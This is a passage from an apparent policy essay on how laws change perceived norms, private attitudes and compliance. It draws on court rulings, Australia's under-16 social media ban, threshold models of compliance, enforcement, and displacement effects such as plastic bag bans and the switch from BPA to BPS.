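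In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own attitudes had not changed. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate dataset, where they compared different people before and after the ruling.

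They also ran a controlled experiment before the decision. When they presented a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage as likely, both participants' perceptions of the norm and their own attitudes moved towards support. Those changes may have faded once the news was no longer fresh, or participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The survey avoids some of these problems, but it had no comparison group because the ruling applied to the whole country, so media coverage could have caused the change in perceptions.

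The US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which most of the public opposed, provides a test of that possibility. In June 2022, it ended the constitutional protection of abortion established by *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. A draft had leaked on 2 May. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed 2,133 Americans in April, before the leak. They surveyed the same people again after the leak and after the ruling, and each time also surveyed about 5,000 new people.

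Perceived support for legal abortion rose after the ruling, by 2.4 points among repeat participants and by 2.0 points in the new samples. It should have fallen if people treated the ruling as evidence of what the public wanted. These changes are small, but Clark and colleagues point out that Americans' actual support had risen by only about 6 points in the previous decade. The researchers first asked about perceived support after the leak, so they could not measure any change caused by the leak.

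People's own moral views of abortion did not change. Support for legal access rose by 2.6 points in the new samples but did not change significantly among the people interviewed repeatedly.

Clark and colleagues think people were responding more to coverage of public opinion than to the Court. Of 21 polls taken around that time, 20 showed strong support for abortion rights, and about 4 million tweets engaged with such polls immediately after the ruling. Their explanation is plausible, but their data on individuals cannot confirm it. People who learnt about the leak from social media perceived more public support for abortion, but they were also more supportive themselves, and may already have been before they read anything there.

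The Court did directly influence some opinions on narrower questions. After the leak, the share of people who thought it should overturn *Roe* rose by 3.0 points in the repeated sample and 6.4 points in the new one, mostly because Republicans changed their answers. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks. After the ruling, respondents' average estimate of when a fetus becomes viable fell from just over 15 weeks to just under. Few people have a firm opinion about such a number, so respondents may have relied on the one in the news.

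The ruling also affected the Court's perceived legitimacy, which fell by about 11 points among Democrats between April and the end of June and rose among Republicans. Other controversial rulings that June may have contributed, but the change began after the leak, before any other major decisions. Rasmusen's point that a government can lose credibility therefore seems to apply to courts too, though here the loss depended on which party people supported.

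### Attitudes over several years

These surveys were too short to detect slow changes in private attitudes. Galbiati and colleagues' data covered 11 days, and Clark and colleagues asked about personal views of abortion over about six weeks. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times over 11 years, which allowed a longer comparison. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) analysed about a million tests of attitudes towards gay people from Project Implicit, a website where visitors can measure their own biases. Some tests asked for opinions directly (explicit bias), and others inferred them (implicit bias).

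Anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalised same-sex marriage. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.*, it fell about twice as fast afterwards. But in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did so nationwide, bias had been falling and then rose after the ruling.

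Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told the online magazine Inverse that the data could not explain this backlash and that he suspected it had since faded. In a McGill University press release (2019), he suggested that support in those states might still have been too low for most people to accept the ruling. People there may also have resented having the decision imposed from outside, which would fit Roy's argument that people care more about their own group's opinion than the nation's.

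The faster decline in the other states is weaker evidence that laws change attitudes, because opinion there may have been about to shift more quickly anyway. Hehman accepts that laws and attitudes could influence each other. People who choose to test their biases online may also differ from the rest of the public, and the kind of person who does so may have changed over the years.

Galbiati and colleagues cite a study by Aksoy and others (2020) that also links legal recognition of same-sex unions in Europe to more favourable attitudes. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on how sexual minority adults experienced legalisation, found that studies generally reported more public support for their rights afterwards. The review did not establish whether the laws created that support or reflected it.

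### Obscenity rulings, ethical socks and a duty to vote

Experiments can avoid the problem of timing by choosing at random who learns about a law. Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, hired data-entry workers to transcribe news reports of American court decisions about obscenity, which gave the workers an ordinary reason to read the reports closely. Some workers received progressive decisions and others conservative ones. Reading progressive decisions made workers' own sexual attitudes more liberal and changed what they thought others approved of, but did not change their reported behaviour. Most people have probably thought less about obscenity law than about abortion or marriage, which may be why a few news reports could change the workers' attitudes.

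Germany's Supply Chain Act requires companies to check for human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers. In *The expressive function of legal norms*, Engler, Gleue and colleagues told a random part of a representative sample of 1,017 Germans about the Act, then asked the whole sample how much they would pay for socks with an ethical label. The information taught people what the Act was for, but had no significant effect on what they would pay, what they thought people should buy or what they believed others thought. People who perceived a stronger norm offered more for the socks, so norms may well have mattered, but learning about the law did not measurably change them. The Act places duties only on companies, so shoppers might reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to do with their own choices.

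By contrast, a law that placed a duty directly on citizens seems to have changed their behaviour with almost no penalty. In the mid-twentieth century, five of Switzerland's 26 cantons fined people who did not vote, usually less than a dollar. Four later abolished the duty. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) compared turnout in national elections across all the cantons from 1951 to 1999, and estimated that abolition reduced it by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

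Such a small fine could hardly explain this drop. To check whether even small burdens strongly affected turnout, Funk looked at the introduction of postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polling station. It did not significantly increase turnout. She concludes that the duty mattered because of its moral message. But she had only four changes in the law to study, and two of those cantons introduced postal voting when they abolished the duty, so separating the two effects depends on her statistical model.

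The effect also varied widely. Turnout fell most where it had been highest under the duty, and did not fall detectably in Zurich, where it had already been declining. Perhaps people felt bound by the duty only while they saw most of their neighbours obeying it, as Cooter's theory suggests. Funk measured only turnout, so her results cannot show whether people changed their minds about voting or merely stopped expecting others to disapprove of them for not voting.

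### From speed limits and rulings to technologies

The table compares the results by what each study measured. A dash means that there is no reported result.

| Study | Perceived norm | Private attitude | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | Jumped at most limits | Jumped at most limits | – |
| Galbiati and colleagues | Rose by 3 to 14 points | Little or no change | Fewer outings |
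| Tankard and Paluck, survey | Moved with the ruling | No change | – |
| Tankard and Paluck, experiment | Moved with the ruling | Moved with the ruling | – |
| Clark and colleagues | Moved about 2 points against the ruling | Little or no change | – |
| Ofosu and colleagues | – | Bias fell faster after state laws, rose in 15 states after the federal ruling | – |
| Chen and Yeh | Shifted | Became more liberal | No change |
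| Engler and colleagues | No change | No change | No change in willingness to pay |
| Funk | – | – | Turnout fell by 6 to 10 points |

Perceived norms changed more readily than private attitudes in the three surveys taken around real legal changes. A person's belief about what millions of strangers think is usually a guess, so a single piece of news can change it, whereas their own opinion on marriage or abortion may rest on religion, experience and years of argument. Private attitudes were easier to change in experiments, particularly when the question concerned knowingly breaking a law or a subject people had rarely considered.

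A ban should therefore change private attitudes most easily when the technology is new and few people have a settled view of it. But fewer people may hear about such a ban than about a famous Supreme Court case. The stories in the experiments on legal limits also reminded participants what the law was, and Roy's evidence suggests that people outside an experiment often don't know the law.

The weak British results for driving suggest that a ban will do less to increase disapproval of offenders if people can break it by accident or if it is hard to tell whether they have broken it. A ban on holding a phone at the wheel should do better than a speed limit, since drivers don't pick up phones by accident. But speed limits had a strong effect among Chinese students, so the same type of law may not work equally well everywhere.

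Rulings about rights are a less direct guide to the effects of a technology ban. The marriage ruling allowed something, and *Dobbs* let states decide what to forbid. Neither ordered people to give up a product they were using, and none of these studies measured whether people switched to a substitute. The lockdown is closer to such a ban because it suddenly prohibited ordinary behaviour. But it came during an emergency, almost everyone heard about it, and many people already supported it more than their compatriots realised. Most product bans would probably shift perceived norms less.

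Many technology bans also apply to manufacturers and sellers, and let users keep what they have. The German result gives some reason to doubt that such a ban would change what users think of their own behaviour, but one experiment about socks is weak evidence for a general rule.

If most people privately support a ban but think that others don't, passing it can correct their mistake, as the lockdown apparently did. But if most people oppose it, the argument that follows may make their opposition more visible, as happened after *Dobbs*. Before legislating, a government could find out which is more likely by asking people what they think of the technology and what they believe others think.

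## Why people ignore bans that their peers ignore

Someone may know about a ban, think it reasonable and still break it because everyone around them does. A teenager who gives up a social media app loses little if her friends leave too, but a lot if they stay. Her compliance threshold is the share of her peers who must obey before she will. Each person's choice changes the share that everyone else sees, so compliance can grow or collapse even if the law and people's opinions of it stay the same.

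### Ten people with different thresholds

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the logic in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Applied to a ban, a person's threshold is the share of the group that must obey before they will. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70, 80, 90 and 90%. The first obeys whatever the others do, and the last two obey only if nearly everybody does. If strict policing makes six of them obey and then ends, each person compares that 60% with their own threshold. Only four people have thresholds of 60% or lower, so compliance falls to 40%, and then to 20%, where it stays.

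| Share obeying now | Thresholds met | Share obeying next |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0, 20, 50, 60 | 40% |
| 40% | 0, 20 | 20% |
| 20% | 0, 20 | 20% |
| 70% | 0, 20, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70 | 70% |

Compliance that starts at 60% falls to 40% and then to 20%, where it stays. If the police had persuaded one more person, compliance would have stayed at 70%, this group's tipping point, without further policing. More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. When compliance is at x, it grows if F(x) is greater than x, shrinks if F(x) is less than x, and stays the same if the two are equal.

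The average threshold in this group is 60%, yet compliance that starts at 60% collapses, so the average is a poor guide to the tipping point. If one of the three people with a threshold of 70% needed 80% instead, compliance of 70% would fall to 60% and then collapse as before. Two towns with almost identical residents could therefore respond to the same ban in opposite ways. Cooter's dividing line of 75% was an illustration, and to find the tipping point for a real ban, researchers have to ask the people concerned about their thresholds.

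### Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

A team including the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, the psychologist Angela Duckworth and Cass Sunstein studied this in Australia. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, even with a parent's consent. When the ban began, companies that failed to comply risked fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children who keep an account and parents who help them face no penalty. The law does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp.

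For their working paper, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026, along with 300 American teenagers. They surveyed another 328 Australians in April about thresholds. Among the 14- and 15-year-olds in the first survey, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week. Among Australians aged 16 to 18, whom the ban does not cover, 87.1% had. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, then

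compliance = 1 − 63.8/87.1 = 27%

The older teenagers are an imperfect comparison group because use rises with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18. Comparing with only the 16-year-olds would reduce the estimate to about 21%. Comparing with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom used the platforms, would raise it to 35%, but they may differ from Australians in other ways.

Teenagers might also have hidden their use, so the researchers asked respondents to roll a die in private and answer "yes" on a one, "no" on a six and truthfully on anything else. Nobody could tell what an individual "yes" meant, but the researchers could work out the overall rate. For example, if 60% say yes, about 17 points come from people who rolled a one. The other 43 come from the two thirds who answered truthfully, which puts true use at about 65%. The method gave 64.5%, almost the same as the direct question.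 Some respondents may have misunderstood the instructions, but the result suggests that few were embarrassed to admit breaking the ban.

The banned teenagers had little reason to fear breaking the ban. Only 22% believed that users faced consequences, and 75% thought the ban was easy to get around. Most had nothing to get around, since 64% had not lost an account. Respondents knew of peers who lied when a platform checked their age (57%), borrowed a parent's or older sibling's account (42%) or disguised their location with a VPN (30%). A quarter of those still using the platforms said that a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them sign up again after losing an account.

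Teenagers also seem more likely to ignore a ban when they think their friends do. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought none of their five closest friends still used a banned platform, 15% used one themselves, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. Friends may influence each other to stay, but teenagers who like social media may also choose friends who like it, or assume that their friends behave as they do. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

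### What teenagers said it would take

In the second survey, teenagers subject to the ban guessed that 30% of their peers were complying, close to the researchers' estimate. On average, they said that 68% would have to comply before they did so themselves. When the researchers plotted F(x) from such answers, it equaled x only at about 15%. Compliance of 27% was therefore more than the group could sustain, and the researchers predicted that it was more likely to fall than rise. They reached a similar number by asking those complying whether they would continue if only a third of their peers did. About 42% said they would stop, which would leave 58% of 27%, or roughly 15%.

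The prediction rested on little data. The researchers drew the curve from 129 teenagers' guesses about how much compliance among peers a typical person their age would require before complying. When the researchers asked respondents about their own thresholds, the self-sustaining level was 28% for those asked about peers their age and 26% for those asked about pupils at their school, both close to the existing level of compliance. Fewer than 50 respondents answered each version of the question. Bursztyn and colleagues later used a larger sample and put the level in the low single digits. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do in a situation they have never been in.

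Sunstein writes in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law* that Australia would reach the tipping point if about 70% of 14- and 15-year-olds stayed off the platforms. But in his own team's paper, the median teenager thought a typical peer would require 80%, which suggests that 70% compliance would satisfy no more than half of them and would start to fall. Going by those answers, the group has no tipping point. Platforms could still force compliance up, but it would fall again if they stopped enforcing the ban.

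Status may also discourage compliance. Of the respondents, 44% said people who complied were less popular than those who did not, 5% said they were more popular, and the rest saw no difference. Among the banned teenagers in the second survey, current users of the platforms had about twice as many Instagram followers as non-users, although people who still use Instagram have more opportunity to gain followers.

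Bursztyn and colleagues add popularity to their model by giving influential people more weight. In the group of ten, suppose the three people who hold out at 70% compliance are popular, and each attracts as much attention as two of the others. The seven who obey now receive only 7/13, or 54%, of the group's attention. That meets just three people's thresholds, and compliance eventually falls to the one person who would obey alone. If the popular members had been among the first to obey, the others would have followed. The researchers contrast Australia's ban with smoking, which higher-status people gave up first.

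### The fall by June

The researchers surveyed 792 teenagers in June, two months after the first results. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), the revised version of their paper, reports that compliance had fallen to about 5%. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, the share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used a banned platform in the past week rose from 64% to 92%. Half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one platform and then returned once they realised most others were carrying on as normal, and 63% said more of their friends were on social media than a month earlier.

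The threshold model predicted this fall in compliance, but the fall is suspiciously large. If the researchers calculated compliance as before, about 97% of the teenagers outside the ban must have reported using the platforms in June, up from 87% in spring. The ban hardly explains that rise, so some other change in the respondents or the survey may have contributed to both the rise in use and the fall in compliance. Compliance also collapsed among 93 teenagers who answered both times, so a change in who responded is a less likely explanation, but a change in how people answered remains possible.

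Other researchers had already found high use in spring. The Next Web's *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026) reports a *British Medical Journal* study in which 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using the platforms three months after the ban began. But Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, that put active use at 61% for the same ages and period. If the higher figure is more accurate, fewer teenagers gave up social media initially, and fewer went back.

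Nearly all of this evidence comes from teenagers' reports about themselves, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the subject. Bursztyn founded and runs NOMO Technologies, which makes digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both own shares. The company had no part in the research, but the paper recommends tools that cap time on social media as an alternative to outright bans. The main findings on low compliance also draw on evidence beyond the team's surveys.

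### The regulator's findings and the government's reply

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, reports in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under the ban by mid-December 2025. The number of children who lost access is much smaller, because many have several accounts. eSafety also surveyed 898 parents early in 2026. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), it surveyed about 1,000 parents and children, from families with children aged 10 to 15, before the ban and again in March and April.

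| Source | Measure | Before, or comparison group | With the ban | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, parents | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% | 37% |
| eSafety, children | Has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| eSafety, children | Uses social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, spring | Used a banned platform in the past week | 87.1% | 63.8% | 27% |

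The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The law covers accounts, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in has not evaded it, but Bursztyn and colleagues count that child as non-compliant. Parents probably overestimate the ban's effect, since the share who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33% after it began.

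Perceptions changed more than use did. The share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. The share of parents who thought accounts were common among their child's peers fell from 73% to 60%. Parents' support for the ban, which is closer to a private attitude, stayed at about 68%. This pattern resembles the surveys around new laws in the previous section, and it counts against Bursztyn and colleagues' view that the social environment had barely changed. But eSafety had no comparison group, and a national advertising campaign had promoted the ban since October.

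When eSafety asked children why they still had an account, half said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. A teenager in that position has kept her account without weighing up what her friends are doing, so the threshold model explains little about her behaviour until somebody closes it.

The Australian government blames the companies. In October 2026, communications minister Anika Wells said, "The law is not failing – platforms are failing to comply with the law." The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that she expected court action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. By then the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given eSafety the power to demand documents and question employees. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*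 (2026) describes the court's hearing in November.

On 25 November Parliament also passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care. It raises the maximum fine to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover if that exceeds A$109.2 million. According to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026), Wells says platforms will have to keep under-16s away from features such as recommendations and endless feeds. In early December the law was still awaiting formal assent, and its main duty begins a year after assent. Unlike the original ban, it could make the platforms less attractive to children who stay on them.

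Wells and the researchers may both be right. The platforms have not yet seriously tried to remove most underage users, so nobody knows what would happen if they did. If teenagers' stated thresholds are accurate, the platforms would have to keep checking ages indefinitely, because many of the users they removed would come back as soon as they could.

### When witnesses stop reporting

Peers influence whether people obey a ban partly because people want to do what their friends do. They also matter because police and regulators rely on the public to report violations. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model this second effect. In their model, the law sets an upper limit on some harmful behaviour, and people meet in pairs, each preferring a partner who behaves as they do. People who obey the law have reason to report a partner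 who breaks it, but those who break it themselves keep quiet. A stricter limit puts more people in violation, which gives them a reason not to report others.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose the police catch 10% of offenders unaided, and that a law-abiding witness reports an offence half the time. If s is the share of people who obey the law, an offender's chance of punishment is

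0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × s

Suppose the fine is 100 and the benefit of breaking the law is 30. When 80% of people obey, the chance of punishment is 46%, so the expected fine is 46, more than the benefit. When only 20% obey, the chance falls to 19% and the expected fine to 19, less than the benefit. The tipping point is at about 44% obedience. Below it, each new offender also means one fewer witness, which makes the next offence less likely to be punished.

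Acemoglu and Jackson find that tighter limits and higher fines restrain people who obey the law but may worsen the behavior of those who still break it. The mildest offenders are the first to stop breaking the law, and the rest adapt to each other because only other offenders won't report them.

Bans on duelling are an extreme case of laws far removed from the norms of the people they governed. Under Louis XIII and Cardinal Richelieu, a French edict of 1626 threatened duellists with punishments including death. The next year the crown beheaded the Count of Bouteville, who had fought more than 20 duels and chose a public square in Paris for his last. Noblemen kept duelling. The witnesses were the seconds, who were accomplices, and friends, who would have disgraced themselves by informing. In England, killing a man in a duel was murder, but juries seldom convicted. The House of Lords tried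 the Earl of Cardigan in 1841 for wounding an officer in a duel, and acquitted him because the prosecution had not properly proved his opponent's full name.

British officers largely stopped duelling around the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1844, after an officer had killed his brother-in-law in a duel, the army changed its rules so that officers who duelled could lose their commissions. This penalty was milder than hanging, but fellow officers were willing to impose it. The army also declared that an honourable man could apologise for a wrong or accept an apology, which gave officers a respectable way to refuse a duel, the mechanism Lessig describes. Duelling was already in decline, however, so the new rules may have just hastened its end.

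Australia's ban has a similar problem with witnesses. Parents and siblings are best placed to report a child's account, but some helped create it. eSafety found that even parents who wanted to report an account generally lacked an accessible and effective way to do so.

### When officials will not enforce the law

Police officers, prosecutors, jurors and judges belong to the society whose norms a law tries to change. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the American legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that they are torn between a duty to apply the law and a reluctance to condemn conduct they regard as fairly ordinary. They apply the law if the penalty is only slightly harsher than they think right, but if it is much harsher, officers give warnings, prosecutors drop charges and juries acquit. Other people notice and conclude that the conduct can't be so bad. Kahan's examples include drink-driving,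 domestic violence and date rape.

By his argument, raising a penalty can reduce the punishment an offender should expect. In the example above, with 20% of people obeying, doubling the fine to 200 would raise the expected fine from 19 to 38, enough to deter people who gain 30 from the offence. But if witnesses think the new fine is outrageous and report one offence in ten instead of one in two, the chance of punishment drops to about 12%, and the expected fine is only 24.

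Kahan recommends starting with a mild penalty that officials are willing to impose. Enforcing it makes the conduct look a little worse, so officials and the public then accept a somewhat harsher penalty, and the process repeats. Acemoglu and Jackson also recommend tightening the law gradually, but for a different reason. Most people still obey the law when a limit becomes slightly stricter, so they continue to report offenders. Once behaviour has adjusted, the government can tighten the limit again.

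Another American legal scholar, William Stuntz, argued in *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000) that bans on vices such as drinking, gambling and drugs could damage the norms they were meant to support. So many people break these laws that the police have to choose whom to arrest, and they tend to choose the easiest targets, such as dealers and buyers on the streets of poor neighbourhoods. People there see others elsewhere go unpunished for the same thing, and may conclude that the real offence is being poor or black. The law then loses its power to persuade them that drugs are wrong. A mild penalty would not necessarily solve this problem, because the cause is selective enforcement.

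Australia avoids this danger by not punishing children. But Bursztyn and colleagues think this has a drawback, because teenagers never see anyone express disapproval on the law's behalf, while they see their friends using the platforms every day.

### Gradual and sudden change

The advice to tighten the law gradually fits some cases well. Swedish lawmakers took more than two decades to reach a full ban on smacking, and they did not have to force the final step on a hostile public. But the ten-person example seems to support the opposite advice. A government that gradually raised compliance from 20% to 60% would lose all its gains when it relaxed enforcement, while one that went straight to 70% could keep them.

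Sudden changes have worked. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters opposed switching from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government made the switch anyway, on a single morning in September 1967, and drivers complied. A gradual switch would have been unworkable. Australia restricted guns almost as abruptly. Twelve days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns in return for compensation. South Korea's limit on gifts and Britain's first lockdown also changed behaviour quickly.

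These bans succeeded without officials having to punish large numbers of people for something their neighbours thought harmless. Swedish drivers wanted above all to drive on the same side of the road as each other. Many Koreans had disliked the expense of gifts, Britons already supported most lockdown measures, and gun owners were a minority whom the state paid to comply. The French edict against duelling was just as sudden, but the men it threatened thought obeying it would disgrace them.

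Kahan's advice to proceed gradually is most useful when a ban can be introduced in small steps and depends on the cooperation of people who don't yet agree with it. It is less useful when a choice has no halfway point. When almost everyone would be content to change if the others did, one large push should work better than several small ones.

Many teenagers say they would leave social media if enough others did, but that doesn't mean they want everyone to leave. In an American survey that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, only 32% of teenagers said they would prefer a world without social media, compared with 72.5% of parents. A sudden, strictly enforced removal of accounts might work while enforcement lasted, without changing many teenagers' minds.

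A more gradual approach would limit how long teenagers spend on the platforms. In the main Australian survey, 72% of under-16s preferred an app with time controls to an outright ban, though their answers were not binding. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest applying the ban by school year instead of by age. In their April survey, nearly four in ten of the average 15-year-old's classmates were 16 or older and could use the platforms openly.

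The ban could also take hold one age group at a time, if children who never open an account miss having one less than children who lose theirs. eSafety found a hint of this among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, who reported less pressure than before to allow what other parents allow and showed more sign of changing norms than parents of teenagers did. But younger children will also see what older ones do, and nearly all of the 14- and 15-year-olds were still online in June.

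## Where banned use goes

A teenager who gives up Instagram because of Australia's ban still wants to talk to her friends, and she can legally do so on WhatsApp. Almost any ban displaces some use in this way, which sceptics treat as evidence that bans are futile. Whether the displacement cancels a ban's benefit depends on how much use moves and how harmful the substitute is.

### How use moves

After a ban, people often switch to a legal product that does the same job, especially if they badly need the job done and the substitute does it well. Lawmakers make switching easier when they define the banned product narrowly, because manufacturers can design around the definition. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2020) give the example of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After the US government banned them, gun makers offered "binary triggers", which fire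 once when the shooter pulls the trigger and again on release.

A ban can also push sellers towards a stronger version of the same product. A lorry carrying 1,000 litres of 5% beer holds 50 litres of pure alcohol, while the same volume of 40% whisky contains 400. A smuggler who runs the same risk of arrest with either load will prefer the whisky. This pressure is weaker if sellers are unlikely to be caught, or if the product can't be made more compact.

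New suppliers quickly replace the old ones when starting production is cheap. Anyone with fruit, sugar and yeast can make alcohol, but few people can build a chemical plant. If a ban covers only some sellers, customers can go to the others. *It's in the bag?* found that when Californian cities and counties banned plastic carrier bags at grocery shops, some food spending moved to exempt shops and restaurants. Sales of food to eat at home fell by 1.8%, a surprisingly large drop given how minor the inconvenience was.

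Whether use moves to another jurisdiction depends on how far away it is, how closely officials watch the border and how much the product is worth for its weight. Smuggling whisky across a lake can pay well, but nobody would do it with carrier bags. (The section "Restrictions on the most capable AI systems" asks whether AI development would move abroad.)

Finally, people may keep using the banned product in secret. This is easier when the product is small and witnesses don't want to report it. Hidden use can be more harmful than open use, as when drivers hold their phones in their laps. Adda and Cornaglia (2010, cited in a preliminary version of Taylor's 2017 *Bag Leakage*) found that bans on smoking in public places moved smokers into private ones, where they exposed non-smokers, especially young children, to smoke. But Carpenter, Postolek and Warman (2011) found no such shift into homes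 in Canada.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

The effect of a ban on total harm is

harm avoided = (harm per unit of banned use × its fall) − (harm per unit of substitute use × its rise)

Suppose a ban reduces use of a product by 100 units and increases use of a substitute by 60, so the displacement share is 60%. If each unit of the banned product causes 1 unit of harm, the ban's net effect on harm depends on how much harm each unit of the substitute causes.

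| Harm per unit of the substitute | Calculation | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 − 0.5 × 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 − 1 × 60 | 40 |
| 1.67 | 100 − 1.67 × 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 − 2 × 60 | −20 |

When 60% of the banned use moves to a substitute, the ban does more harm than good only if the substitute is more than 1.67 times as harmful as the original. This break-even ratio is 1 divided by the share of use that moves. If only 20% moves, the substitute would have to be five times as harmful to cancel the ban's benefit, and if all of it moves, the ban does net harm whenever the substitute is worse than the original.

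A product may cause several kinds of harm, and its substitute may cause less of one and more of another. Each kind then needs its own calculation, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

### Plastic bags and bin liners

In *Bag leakage*, Taylor (2019) measured how bag use shifted after Californian cities and counties began to ban thin plastic carrier bags. The bans started at different times, so she could compare sales in places that already had a ban with sales in places that did not yet have one. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Banning Plastic Bags Doesn't Work as Intended*, her data covered 139 local bans and 546 retailers.

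The bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carrier bags a year, but shoppers bought 12 million pounds more bin liners, which offset 30% of the reduction. Sales rose by 120% for small liners (about the size of a carrier bag), 64% for medium liners, and only 6% for tall kitchen bags. Taylor infers that people had been reusing 12 to 22% of their carrier bags to line bins. The University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales* describes a later study that also found large increases for small and medium liners and little change for larger ones.

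Most carrier bags had no such second use, so most of the reduction was not offset elsewhere. For the preliminary version of her paper, Taylor also had observers count bags at the checkouts of seven shops. Without a ban, customers took an average of 3.7 plastic bags each and hardly any others, while under a ban they used an average of 0.5 paper bags and one reusable bag.

Whether the bans helped depends on which harm one counts. Bin liners probably do much less harm as litter, per pound, than the thin carrier bags they replace. Thin carrier bags blow away easily and end up in rivers and the sea, whereas the rubbish inside a bin liner weighs it down.

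The bans compare less favourably on carbon emissions, because shoppers also used over 80 million pounds more paper bags. If a pound of bin liners causes about the same emissions as a pound of carrier bags, the bans saved the emissions from 28 million pounds of plastic and added those from 80 million pounds of paper. They therefore reduced emissions only if a pound of paper causes less than 35% as much as a pound of plastic, even before counting the reusable bags. Taylor thought the bans might well have done harm, judged on carbon alone.

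Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, tested the effect on litter directly. They combined records of 45,067 American shoreline cleanups, in which volunteers counted what they picked up, with the dates of 182 local and state bag policies. Bags' share of the litter was 25 to 47% lower in places with a policy than in places without one. The share had risen almost everywhere, but much less where a policy applied. The difference grew over the first five years, and the researchers found no sign that litter had moved to neighbouring areas. Bottles, straws and food containers did not become rarer in places with bag policies, so a general decline in plastic litter cannot explain the result.

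Partial bans, which allow thicker plastic bags, had the smallest and least certain effect. California's statewide ban, which voters approved in 2016, let shops sell thick "reusable" bags for a small fee, but according to Voice of San Diego (2024), almost nobody used them more than once or twice. Californians threw away about 157,000 tons of plastic bags in 2014, 140,000 in 2018 and 231,000 in 2021.

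Part of that rise was due to the pandemic, when people worried that reusable bags would spread the virus. Measuring by weight also exaggerates the increase, because a thick bag weighs several times as much as a thin one, so Californians may have thrown away more plastic but fewer bags. The state nevertheless decided that the exemption had failed and passed a stricter law, which took effect in January 2026 (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

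Chicago had the same problem after it banned thin plastic bags in 2015, because shops could hand out thicker ones instead. In 2017 it replaced the ban with a tax of 7 cents on every disposable bag, paper or plastic. Shoppers could then avoid paying only by bringing their own bag or going without one. Papp and Oremus also found some evidence that fees reduce litter more than bans do, but it is not yet strong. A ban that leaves out close substitutes may therefore achieve less than a small charge that covers them.

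### Replacing one bisphenol with another

Till receipts are usually made of thermal paper, which darkens when heated because it contains a chemical called a developer. For years the most common developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which interferes with hormones and may damage fertility. In 2016 the European Union decided to restrict BPA in thermal paper from January 2020, mainly to protect cashiers. The law did not restrict bisphenol S (BPS), a closely related chemical.

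*The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), a report by the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, reports that manufacturers sold about 101,000 tonnes less BPA paper in the last year before the deadline and about 83,000 tonnes more BPS paper. The increase in BPS paper was equal to 82% of the decrease in BPA paper. The agency had to estimate which developers some imported paper contained, but the figure was 75% for members of the European trade association, who reported their own sales.

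Thermal paper needs a chemical developer, and businesses still wanted to print receipts, so demand for a substitute for BPA was nearly guaranteed. BPS was already on the market, and manufacturers knew how to use it. Few customers would have noticed the change or known that a receipt labelled "BPA-free" might contain a similar chemical.

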